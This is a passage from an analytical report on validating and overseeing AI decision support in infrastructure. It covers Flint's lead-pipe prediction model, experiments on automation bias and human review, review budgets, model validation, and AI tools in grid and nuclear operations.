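| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |

The model correctly predicted that most digs here would find copper, but it overestimated the probability of hazardous lines. Its probabilities implied about 300 in these 1,565 digs, and crews found about 130. In the five precincts where the model predicted the most lead, crews dug at only 74 homes, and nearly all had hazardous lines. In the Fifth Ward, where it predicted an 80 percent success rate, 156 of 163 digs found lead. The model was therefore useful for choosing where to dig first, but its probabilities were less reliable for choosing which homes to skip.

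The 2018 results don't show that Flint needed machine learning. AECOM was not trying to find as much lead as possible, so the results compare the model with a policy of spreading the work around, not with engineers' best judgement. The old records and the history of the city's construction also pointed to the older central districts. Before the researchers joined, officials had found hazardous lines at 33 of the first 36 homes by looking for high lead levels and vulnerable residents. To find out whether the model beat the available alternative, the city would have had to compare the model's list with a simpler one, such as one that put the oldest homes first.

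Crews also couldn't always follow a ranking. If they had, most of the last homes should have had copper lines. But by the official totals, roughly half of the digs under the settlement after October 2020 found hazardous lines, a higher rate than in the previous 20 months, probably because some owners had refused permission or could not be reached.

The researchers had an interest in the outcome. They later founded BlueConduit, which sells the method, and Schwartz gave evidence for the plaintiffs. This interest matters less for the totals, which come from the city's own digging records, than for choices such as which precincts to highlight.

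### Ranking homes or ruling them out

People who say the model saved money assume that the city would stop digging once it had found the lead. If the city has to check every home, it eventually pays to dig up every copper pipe, and digging in a better order saves little. Water Online reported that Flint spent $19.4 million reburying copper pipes after it dropped the model, but the city would have had to dig up most of those pipes later.

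The model's main benefit was helping the city remove lead pipes sooner. It is hard to say how much harm the delay did. EGLE reports that Flint's water has tested below the federal action level for lead since July 2016, and the city provided filters. But NRDC's *Legal Battle to Remove Flint’s Lead Pipes is Officially Closed* notes that health experts consider no level of exposure safe.

Schwartz himself supported checking every line. In Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues*, he said the model would help the city choose which homes to visit next. Under that arrangement, a low probability delayed a family's excavation but did not cancel it.

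The federal court drew the same distinction in 2020, when the city wanted to skip most of 180 homes in two neighbourhoods where it said the houses dated from the 1990s or later. The model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of the homes, and crews had already found them at three of the eight homes they had checked there. Judge David Lawson ordered the city to continue excavating unless a resident declined. He wrote that the parties had agreed that only excavation could prove what a line was made of, and that the likelihood of finding lead affected only how urgent the work was.

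The dispute supports the argument from legitimacy, since even an accurate prediction did not entitle the city to leave a home out. The 2019 agreement kept each household's right to an excavation and used the model to set the order. Lawyers negotiated it, so it is only indirect evidence of what residents wanted. NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains* describes an online map that NRDC and the researchers published in 2020. The map showed the known or likely material of each home's line, so residents could see the advice for themselves.

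Owners had the right to refuse an excavation, but on the last day of the work, crews cut off the water at the one remaining property whose owner would not allow an inspection. Anyone who wants service restored at such a property must now pay for the inspection and any new pipe. Michigan Public's *The decade long effort to replace Flint's lead service lines is complete* (July 2026) reported that many residents still doubted their water was safe after the lines were replaced.

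## Whether human review catches wrong advice

Most positions on AI advice depend on a person noticing when the advice is wrong. Professional guidance gives engineers a duty to review AI output, and some laws require human oversight. In experiments, reviewers catch many mistakes, but the proportion varies widely. They do worst when a mistake is rare or takes specialist knowledge to recognise.

### Following wrong advice and missing what it leaves out

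Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) calls commission and omission errors. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, such as a beam size that is too small. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an inspector looks only at the cracks a model has circled on a photograph and overlooks one it missed. Reviewing the advice does little to prevent omission errors, because the advice leaves out whatever the system missed. For example, a list of addresses where crews should dig for lead pipes does not include the ones where the model failed to find them.

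### Which mistakes reviewers notice

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a large randomised experiment as evidence of automation bias. In that experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI system, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and how. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

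| Kind of mistake | Caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke one of the task's rules | 31% |

People missed more than two-thirds of the mistakes that required them to apply a rule, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Similarly, an engineer reviewing a calculation may notice a misplaced decimal point but miss that the code requires a different load for that type of building.

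Half the participants had to enter the correct number whenever they rejected a figure. This group rejected fewer wrong figures than the others, which Bengio and colleagues present as evidence that extra effort discourages correction. However, the group also rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was no worse (68 percent, against 66 percent for the others). The same requirement could suit a utility that wants fewer false alarms about pipes, but it would be risky for warnings about bridges.

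A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Neither did seeing three wrong figures at the start, even though research on algorithm aversion suggests that early mistakes should make people more suspicious.

People with a negative attitude to AI missed fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Their suspicion helped because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. If only 2 percent had been wrong, their false alarms might have outweighed the extra mistakes they caught, so the result doesn't mean that a firm should appoint sceptics as reviewers.

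### What reviewers have in front of them

Whether reviewers catch a wrong answer also depends on what they check it against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation by a language model. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, but it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong.

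| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average time per answer** | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| **Answers accepted** | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| **Judgements correct** | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| **Wrong answers caught (calculated)** | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

The last row follows from the two rows above it if exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong. The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People with the AI explanation caught only about half as many mistakes as the others, but they offset this by accepting nearly all the correct answers. A firm that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy would hardly notice the missed mistakes.

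The participants were members of the public, and an engineer might read an explanation more critically. Even so, a tool that shows reviewers the relevant clause of a building code seems safer than one that explains why its answer complies.

### Pilots choosing where to land

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the pilots had to choose another airport. A computer system favoured Hanover, the usual alternative, but it had no data on traffic, and Hanover was filling up as other planes bound for Hamburg diverted there. The researchers had told the pilots that the system considered only the factors shown on its screen.

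The pilots worked in four groups of eight. One group saw only a table of information about nearby airports. The second also saw recommendations. The third saw coloured warnings throughout the flight about possible problems at each airport, but no recommendations. The fourth saw warnings during the flight and recommendations once the emergency began.

| Help available | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
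|---|---|
| Information only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous warnings | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

The six pilots in the second group made both kinds of error at once, following poor advice and overlooking a problem that the system had not flagged, even though they were not short of time. The two pilots in that group who considered the traffic had at first ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

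Warnings without recommendations could also mislead. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe.

With just eight pilots in each group, the only statistically significant difference was between those who received recommendations and those who received information alone. The researchers had also tuned the system's scoring formula by hand and designed the scenario to expose its weakness. The experiment shows that professionals can overlook something important when software leaves it out, but not how often this happens in normal work.

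### Rare mistakes are harder to spot

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to baggage screening. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in 10 did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

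Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, partly because people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner, and partly because any particular suspicion is less likely to be right. Suppose a reviewer objects to 60 percent of wrong recommendations and 5 percent of right ones. If 20 percent of recommendations are wrong, three-quarters of her objections are justified, but if only 2 percent are wrong, about a fifth are. In the second case, she may reasonably conclude that most of her doubts are unfounded and stop raising them.

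Improving an AI system can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Suppose reviewers of AI advice missed mistakes at the rates in Wolfe's experiment. If 10 percent of 2,000 recommendations were wrong, reviewers would miss 32 of the 200 mistakes. If the developer cut the error rate to 1 percent, reviewers would miss 6 of the 20. The public would still be better off, but undetected mistakes would fall about fivefold while the AI's error rate fell tenfold.

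Most experiments on human review include many mistakes so that researchers have enough to count, which makes the results harder to apply to everyday work. Engineers who review a fairly accurate tool's advice all day see mistakes less often, and may well catch a smaller share of them than the participants did.

### People with AI, compared with either alone

A human reviewer can catch bad advice but can also reject good advice. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

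People working with AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The engineer judging service lines in the earlier example fits the second case, scoring 77 with advice from a model that scored 80 alone. Combinations also did worse at choosing between options than at creating something, although few of the experiments tested creative tasks.

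The comparison sets a high standard, because an owner often doesn't know in advance whether the engineer or the model is better. Still, the findings support keeping an experienced engineer in charge where the tool is untested and limiting overrides of a pipe model that has proved more accurate than the utility's engineers.

Later studies have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access apparently rejected or never obtained much of its good advice. In contrast, the pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues became more accurate overall with AI advice, even though it sometimes misled them.

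### Experts doing their own work

The strongest evidence of automation bias comes largely from people with little reason to care about the task. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Of the studies that found it, five recruited workers from a website that pays for small tasks, and two gave experts tasks unlike their normal work. Three more tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on tasks that matched their work. The count is approximate because the three groups of studies that found the bias add up to ten rather than nine.

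Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a modest rate of about 7 percent. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting mistakes were larger. More experienced experts relied less on the advice.

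These studies are a good reason not to assume that a bridge engineer will check advice as poorly as an online worker paid per task. But the pilots were also experts doing a realistic version of their job, and most of those who received recommendations missed the traffic problem. Expertise may help less when the fact needed to spot the error is missing from the screen.

None of the experiments described here tested engineers reviewing AI advice on pipes, bridges or power lines. Only 12 of the 41 papers that Ziadeh and Knoche examined tested the experts the system was intended for. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms, 149 of them medical. Applying the results to infrastructure engineers is therefore an educated guess.

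There is also little evidence on how reviewers change over months of use. Only 51 of the 274 trials dealt with repeated exposure to the algorithm. Reviewers might learn where a tool goes wrong, but they might also stop looking or lose the skill they need to check it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became worse at detecting tumours without AI within months of its introduction, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

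Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design that could separate these effects. Some participants always have the algorithm, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. Comparing long-term users with first-time users shows how habit affects decisions, and comparing people who have just lost access with those who never had it shows whether using the algorithm has changed unaided skill. A state highway department with enough inspectors could run such a trial on bridge ratings.

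### Sleipner A and errors in engineering software

Engineers have relied on computed results for decades, and their experience partly fills the gap. The best-known warning is the loss of the Sleipner A platform's concrete base in a Norwegian fjord in August 1991. The contractor was lowering the base in the water to prepare for attaching the deck when a wall failed. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank. Nobody died, but the loss was about $700 million.

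The designers had used finite element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the forces in each. The pieces they chose represented part of the walls badly. According to the mathematician Douglas Arnold's *The Sinking of the Sleipner A Offshore Platform*, the analysis underestimated shear stresses, which act to slide one part of a wall past another, by 47 percent. Poor detailing of the steel reinforcement also contributed to the failure.

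A short hand calculation can expose an error of this size. At a depth of 65 metres, water presses on a wall with a force of about 650 kilonewtons per square metre. Suppose a wall spans 4 metres between two supports. A strip one metre high then carries about 650 × 4 = 2,600 kilonewtons, and each support must resist half of that, about 1,300. If the computer gives about 690, which is 47 percent lower, the engineer knows something is wrong even if she can't tell what.

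The hand calculation works because it uses only the water pressure and the fact that the supports must carry the whole load, so it doesn't depend on how anyone divided the wall into pieces. Robert Selby, Frank Vecchio and Michael Collins report in *The Failure of an Offshore Platform* (1997) that the replacement's designers went back to methods from before widespread computer analysis, and had finished the structural design by the time new computer results were available.

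*Digital reflections* (Lockhart, 2026) describes the Institution of Structural Engineers' review of more than 900 reports to CROSS, a confidential scheme for reporting structural safety concerns. Digital processes played a part in 43 percent of the reports. Calculation errors accounted for 22 percent of all reports, errors in digital models of buildings for 13 percent, and incorrect use of monitoring methods for 8 percent. Because the reports cover only problems that someone noticed and chose to submit, they can't show how common such errors are or what proportion reviewers catch.

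CROSS (2026) describes a structural analysis program whose database contained wrong data for a steel section. If a designer and a checker both used that program, they could make the same error, as they could if they both used the same language model. The manufacturer's published tables would give the checker a separate source.

### A review budget

Samsami argues that an organisation relying on human review should state its review capacity as a number and compare it with the volume of advice. Suppose a utility receives 2,000 recommendations and 2 percent, or 40, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors finds 24 and misses 16. At five minutes per recommendation, the review takes about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. The table shows results under other assumptions. All of these are invented except the 31 percent, which is the catch rate for broken rules in the experiment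 by Beck and colleagues.

| | Hours | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | 167 | 24 | 16 |
| **Reviewer catches 31 percent** | 167 | 12 | 28 |
| **Ten minutes each, 80 percent caught** | 333 | 32 | 8 |
| **Two independent reviewers, 60 percent each** | 333 | 34 | 6 |
| **Only 0.5 percent wrong, 50 percent caught** | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| **20 minutes each on the 500 riskiest, 90 percent caught** | 167 | 27 | 13 |

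The last row assumes that the riskiest 500 recommendations contain 30 of the 40 errors. Reviewing fewer cases more carefully then catches more errors in the same time, but only if the utility can tell which cases are risky.

The row for two reviewers overstates how much they catch, because a mistake that is hard for one person to catch is usually hard for another. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of catching an easy one and a 30 percent chance of catching a hard one. Each reviewer still catches 60 percent overall, but together they miss about 10 errors, nearly all of them hard.

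False alarms can cancel the benefit of review. If the reviewer also rejects 2 percent of the 1,960 correct recommendations, she overturns 39 correct ones while fixing 24 wrong ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, her review does more harm than good when she rejects more than about 1.2 percent of the correct recommendations. The utility can avoid this by treating each rejection as a request for a second check. In this example, an hour-long check of each of her 63 rejections would add 63 hours to the budget.

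Review also becomes more expensive per error caught as the advice improves. In the starting case, the utility spends about seven hours for each error caught, or $700 at $100 an hour. When only 0.5 percent of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, the utility spends about 33 hours, or $3,300. In Flint, digging up a copper pipe by mistake cost about $2,500, so reviewing every recommendation to prevent such digs would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, although preventing a bridge collapse would justify spending far more.

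### Comparing the remedies

Four remedies could make review more effective, and they take very different amounts of time. The hours below are rough, invented figures for the same 2,000 recommendations.

| Remedy | Extra work | Hours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deciding before seeing the advice** | 10 more minutes on each recommendation | 333 | Experiments, mostly with lay people |
| **Independent calculation** | Two hours on each of the 100 most serious | 200 | Engineering practice and past failures |
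| **Planted errors** | Preparing and reviewing 50 | 29 | Experiments on visual search |
| **Sampling** | One hour on each of 200 chosen at random | 200 | Statistical theory |

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice has the most direct experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. Some of the pilots in the diversion study also suggested deciding first. One compared it to a captain who doesn't reveal his choice of airport until the first officer has spoken, so that either can notice the other's mistake.

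This method requires the engineer to do most of the work unaided, which removes much of the time saving that made the AI attractive. A firm could reserve it for decisions with serious consequences, and perhaps a few routine cases each week to keep engineers in practice.

Independent calculation is the best remedy where physical laws give engineers a second way to calculate the answer, as they did for Sleipner A. It can also reveal omissions if the engineer lists the loads herself instead of copying them from the AI's output. It doesn't work well for checking a pipe model's probabilities, and neither does North Carolina's rule that engineers must be able to reproduce AI output.

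Planting errors means putting recommendations known to be wrong in a reviewer's queue and counting how many she catches. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar proposal for "reliance drills", but they cite no trial showing that they work. Airports use this method in baggage screening, where software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards.

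Planted errors also let a utility estimate how many real errors remain after review. If the reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is about 60 percent. If she also finds 24 real errors, there were probably about 40 in total (24 / 0.6), so about 16 remain. With only 50 planted errors, her true catch rate could be from about 45 to 75 percent, so the number remaining could be between about 8 and 29.

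The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. If the planted errors are mostly swapped digits and the real ones are mostly misapplied rules, the estimate will greatly overstate how many real errors the reviewer catches. Someone must also record every planted error and remove it before a crew acts on it.

Sampling measures how often the AI is wrong, but it catches few errors directly. A thorough check of 200 randomly chosen recommendations would find about four of the 40 errors and leave the other 36 for ordinary review. Finding four would suggest an error rate between roughly 0.5 and 5 percent. Sampling is also a slow way to assess the reviewer. If she has missed 16 errors, a random 200 of the recommendations she approved will contain only one or two of them, too few to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. Planted errors measure her performance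 better, with about a seventh of the work.

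## What validation has to show

Human reviewers miss some wrong advice, so an owner needs to know how often an AI system is wrong before relying on it. Validation means gathering evidence that a particular system stays within a tolerable error rate when it advises on a specific decision, for specific assets, under stated conditions. A supplier who says only that a model is 95 percent accurate hasn't specified the decision, the assets, the conditions or the error rate that would be tolerable.

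*Stage 7* of the model-validation guide from CMAC, a medicines-manufacturing research centre, also says that a model's credibility depends on its context of use. Flint's model, for instance, was better at choosing where to dig first than at choosing which homes to skip.

### Stating the use and the cost of each error

Suppose a water utility replaces its oldest mains first and is considering a model that estimates each main's chance of bursting in the next year. The claim to validate might be that using version 4 of the model once a year to choose which of the city's cast-iron mains to replace early will lead to a lower total cost than replacing the oldest first.

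To test this, the utility has to estimate the cost of each kind of error. If replacing a main a year early costs $3,000 and a burst costs $20,000, early replacement is worthwhile when the chance of a burst exceeds $3,000 / $20,000, or 15 percent. An error in the model's probabilities then matters mainly when it puts a main on the wrong side of 15 percent.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) defines model risk as the expected consequence of incorrect or unhelpful outputs. Its example is software that classifies X-ray images of welds. The paper recommends weighing the model's risk against its benefits, while keeping in mind that existing practice also carries risk.

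### Testing on other places and years

Developers usually fit a model to some of the records and test it on the rest. How they divide the records determines what the test can show.

| Records held back for the test | Use that good results support |
|---|---|
| Random mains from the same streets and years | Filling gaps in those streets' records |
| Whole districts | Advice on districts with no burst records |
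| The latest years | Forecasting next year's bursts in the same districts |
| The latest years in whole districts | Forecasting bursts in new districts |

A random split was too easy a test in Flint because neighbouring homes ended up in both the training and test data. Forecasts also need a split by date, and the analyst must use only information that was available at the time of the forecast. If the utility updates a main's condition after it bursts, a model tested on today's register can use the updated condition to "predict" the burst.

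A register can also mislead when it omits mains that have been replaced. If a main from 1930 bursts and crews replace it in 2024, the register may list only the new main. The 1930 mains still listed are the ones that survived, so a model fitted to the current register will underestimate how often old mains burst. If the utility saved a copy of the register at the start of each year, it can avoid both problems by testing the model on those copies.

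### Checking the probabilities

Suppose the model gave each of 500 mains a 10 percent chance of bursting within the year. If it is calibrated, about 50 should burst. If the bursts are also independent, the standard deviation is √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 6.7, so the number of bursts should fall between 37 and 63 in about 95 percent of years.

If 20 burst, the observed rate is 4 percent, and the model seems to have overstated the risk by a factor of 2.5. If 90 burst, the rate is 18 percent, and the model seems to have understated the risk by almost half. Chance alone would not plausibly explain either result if the mains burst independently of one another.

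A hard winter strains every main in the city, so failures are correlated. With 500 mains, even a correlation of 0.01 between any two multiplies the variance of the failure count by 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6, and widens the expected range to between 18 and 82. A count of 20 could then result from a mild winter alone, while 90 would still suggest a fault in the model. The utility should therefore compare several years before adjusting the probabilities.

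The two errors also have different consequences. At 10 percent, the mains were below the 15 percent threshold for early replacement. If their true chance is 4 percent, leaving them in the ground was still the right decision. If it is 18 percent, the utility should have replaced them, and leaving them cost an average of $600 each (0.18 × 20,000 − 3,000), or $300,000 in total. But a model that overstates risk could still waste money elsewhere, if it gives 20 percent to mains whose true chance is 8 percent and the utility replaces them early. The utility should therefore concentrate its checks on mains with stated probabilities near 15 percent, both above and below.

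Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If a tenth of all mains burst each year, a model that gives every main a 10 percent chance of bursting is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the utility choose which to replace.

### When the model should give no advice

Validation should also show where a system is too unreliable to use. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach from vehicle safety: define the conditions the system is meant for, detect when it is operating outside them, and switch to a safe fallback. For a pipe model, the conditions might be cast-iron mains in districts with at least ten years of burst records, and the fallback might be an engineer's judgement.

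The fallback has to be better than the model in those cases. Suppose a model classifies 2,000 service lines and gets 160 wrong. If 75 of the mistakes are among 300 lines with poor records, withholding advice on those lines cuts the model's error rate from 8 to 5 percent. But someone must still classify the 300. If an engineer gets 20 percent of them wrong, she makes 60 mistakes, and the total falls to 145. If she gets 30 percent wrong, she makes 90, and the total rises to 175 even though the model's reported accuracy has improved.

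A system that often refers cases to people can also exhaust their attention. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition whose scoring took account of an operator's limited attention. Software agents ran a simulated grid and could raise an alarm when they had low confidence in their actions. Each alarm used one unit of a simulated operator's attention, which was capped at three units and recovered by 1.5 a day. When the grid failed, an alarm earned credit only if it had come 10 to 60 minutes earlier, so that a person would have had time to study the problem. An agent that let the grid fail without a useful alarm lost 200 points. Because the competition used a formula to represent the operator, it didn't show how real operators respond to alarms.

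### Shadow use

In shadow use, a utility runs a system alongside its existing process and records the system's advice without acting on it. Unlike a test on old records, this exposes the system to the delays, gaps and mistakes in the utility's current data. The engineers should not see the advice, because it could influence the decisions the utility wants to compare it with.

The cases where the engineers and the model disagree show which is more accurate. Suppose they classify 1,000 service lines, disagree on 150, and crews dig up all 150. If the model was right on 90 and the engineers on 60, the model is probably better, since chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2 percent of the time. If they had disagreed on only 60 lines and the split had been 36 to 24, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15 percent of the time, so the utility should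 continue the trial. It should also dig up a random sample of the lines on which they agreed, because both may have been wrong.

Shadow use can't show what engineers will do once they see the advice, so the next stage should be a small trial in which they use it in some districts and work without it in others.

### Widening the role and withdrawing the system

If the trial goes well, the utility can use the advice in more districts or for higher-stakes decisions. It should write down beforehand what would make it pause or withdraw the system. Otherwise, managers may excuse poor results because they have already paid for the system, or drop a good system for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, as Flint did.

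A single limit on the number of bursts may work badly. If the utility paused the model whenever more than 63 of the 500 mains burst, it would pause a well-calibrated model roughly one year in five, given the correlation above. If it waited for more than 82, it would detect a true burst rate of 18 percent in only about two years out of three. The utility could instead investigate above 63 bursts and suspend the advice above 82. It could also pause the model when a new version is introduced, when crews change how they record bursts, or when the number of cases the model declines rises sharply.

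### How much evidence is enough

The best-developed method for matching evidence to risk is ASME V&V 40, a standard the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for computer models used to assess medical devices such as artificial joints. According to slides on the website of NIBIB, a US medical research institute, the risk of using a model depends on how much it influences the decision and on the consequences if its results are wrong. That risk sets the thresholds the evidence must meet. If the organisation cannot get that evidence, it may have to use the model for something else. CMAC's *Stage 3* uses the same two factors to decide how much validation a manufacturing model needs.

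Applying the method to three uses of one crack-detection model would give very different results. The evidence in the last column is a suggestion and does not come from the standard.

| Use | Influence | Consequence of an error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting extra places for inspectors to look | Low | Mostly wasted inspection time | A test on a few hundred known cracks |
| Choosing which bridges get a detailed inspection this year | Medium | A cracked bridge waits longer | Tests on held-out bridges and years, then a year of shadow use |
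| Cancelling scheduled inspections | High | Possible collapse | More cases than most owners have |

A worked example from ASME (2026) uses a model to identify which size of tibial tray, part of an artificial knee, is the worst case for a fatigue test. A laboratory test of a real tray can still reveal a weak design, but if the model identifies the wrong size, the weakest tray might never be tested.

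NAFEMS's *I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work* explains that NASA's standard for models prescribes how much checking each level of risk requires, whereas the V&V 40 committee thought each organisation should determine the risk itself. Leaving that decision to the organisation suits a standard that covers many products, but it lets a utility that wants to use a model require little checking. The committee also had physics-based models in mind. Analysts can check whether such a model solves its equations correctly, but a model fitted to burst records has no physical equations to check, so it needs more evidence from outcomes.

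The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and has a similar gap. According to Samsami's summary of its measurement provisions, an organisation should demonstrate performance in conditions similar to actual use, document how far the results generalise, and explain and validate the model. The framework says it does not set risk tolerance, so an organisation could follow all these provisions and still not know how many mistakes to accept.

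Decision analysis can help an owner decide. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* combines it with the value of information, which is how much a test is likely to improve a decision. Suppose the utility thinks there is a 70 percent chance its model would save $200,000 a year and a 30 percent chance it would lose $300,000. Adopting the model untested is worth $50,000 a year on average (0.7 × 200,000 − 0.3 × 300,000). Suppose also that a test passes 80 percent of good models and 20 percent of bad ones. If the utility adopts the model only after a pass, the average rises to $94,000 (0.7 × 0.8 × 200,000 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 300,000). The test is therefore worth up to $44,000 in the first year.

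If using a bad model would instead cost the owner $30 million, perhaps because it advises on a dam, the same test is worthless, because even after a pass the chance that the model is bad would be too high to justify using it. To have any value, the test would have to reject about 99 percent of bad models while still passing 80 percent of good ones. Higher stakes can therefore require a different kind of test as well as a larger one, and if no such test is available, the owner should give the model less influence.

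### Power grids

GridOptions helps operators at TenneT, the Dutch transmission company, relieve overloaded lines. It suggests ways to rearrange connections inside substations so that power takes different routes. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission control room, although one of them also develops the tool. The first version relies on fast calculation and optimisation, and its developers mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up.

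*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how the software works. The first version covers nine substations. It uses a simplified calculation to screen the possible arrangements for each hour of the next day, including whether the grid would stay within its limits if any one element failed. It then selects 20 to 30 daily schedules that differ in line loading, the amount of switching and the substations involved. The simulator that TenneT already uses in operations then recalculates the flows in more detail, and operators see the results in a table.

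In practice, TenneT used a fixed shortlist of schedules instead of giving operators new ones every day, because the full calculation took too long and operators had to understand each unfamiliar schedule before using it. The company planned to update the shortlist perhaps once a month, after reviewing new schedules with the operators. For each new day, the tool recalculates only how the listed schedules would perform.

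Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple schedules often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent, and that the tool's schedules were significantly better than those operators often considered. They give no figures for the comparison with operators' schedules and leave the analysis of many congested days to a separate article. They note that the forecasts are usually flawed and propose checking schedules afterwards against real-time data. The published evidence justifies showing operators these options, because operators choose among them the evening before and can keep the usual arrangement, but it would not justify applying the top-ranked schedule automatically.

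Similar tools are spreading. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, found partly developed and operational tools at 13 transmission operators, with cost reductions of up to $100 million. However, it considered the technology to be at an early stage.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the North American power grid. Its 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treats these systems as support for human operators and discusses risks such as poor data and overreliance. NERC's binding rules contain less about AI specifically. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), any system with access to the grid's critical computer equipment must meet strict change-management requirements, which may be difficult when a supplier updates a model often. As of August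 2026, no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination.

The electric utility industry is developing its own method for assessing AI risk. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes a project by EPRI, a utility research institute, with NERC as a founding member. The project aims to sort uses of AI into tiers and produce templates for evidence from suppliers and utilities. The templates could help a small utility ask a supplier the right questions, but their value will depend on how strict the requirements are for each tier.

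### Nuclear power

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Like V&V 40, the paper relates the level of concern to the consequences of a failure, but it also considers how much autonomy the system has. It sets out principles and creates no new requirements.

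The regulators did not expect developers to be able to reliably estimate the probability that an AI component would fail. They recommended designing the wider plant to stay safe if the component fails, for example by using conventional safety systems alongside it. Specialists in software reliability gave a similar answer in the 1990s.

A review by Southwest Research Institute for the US nuclear regulator, published in October 2024, found that existing guidance did not cover AI adequately in some areas. Nuclear plants have meanwhile begun with uses where AI has little influence on decisions. In late 2024, the Diablo Canyon plant in California announced a generative AI tool to help staff search its technical documents. A poor search can still lead an engineer to the wrong procedure, but she can read the document before acting on it.

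### Wildfire risk in California

California's electric utilities use risk models to decide where to bury power lines, insulate wires and cut back trees. In 2023, the state's utility regulator approved 1,230 miles of underground lines for Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), at a cost of millions of dollars a mile.

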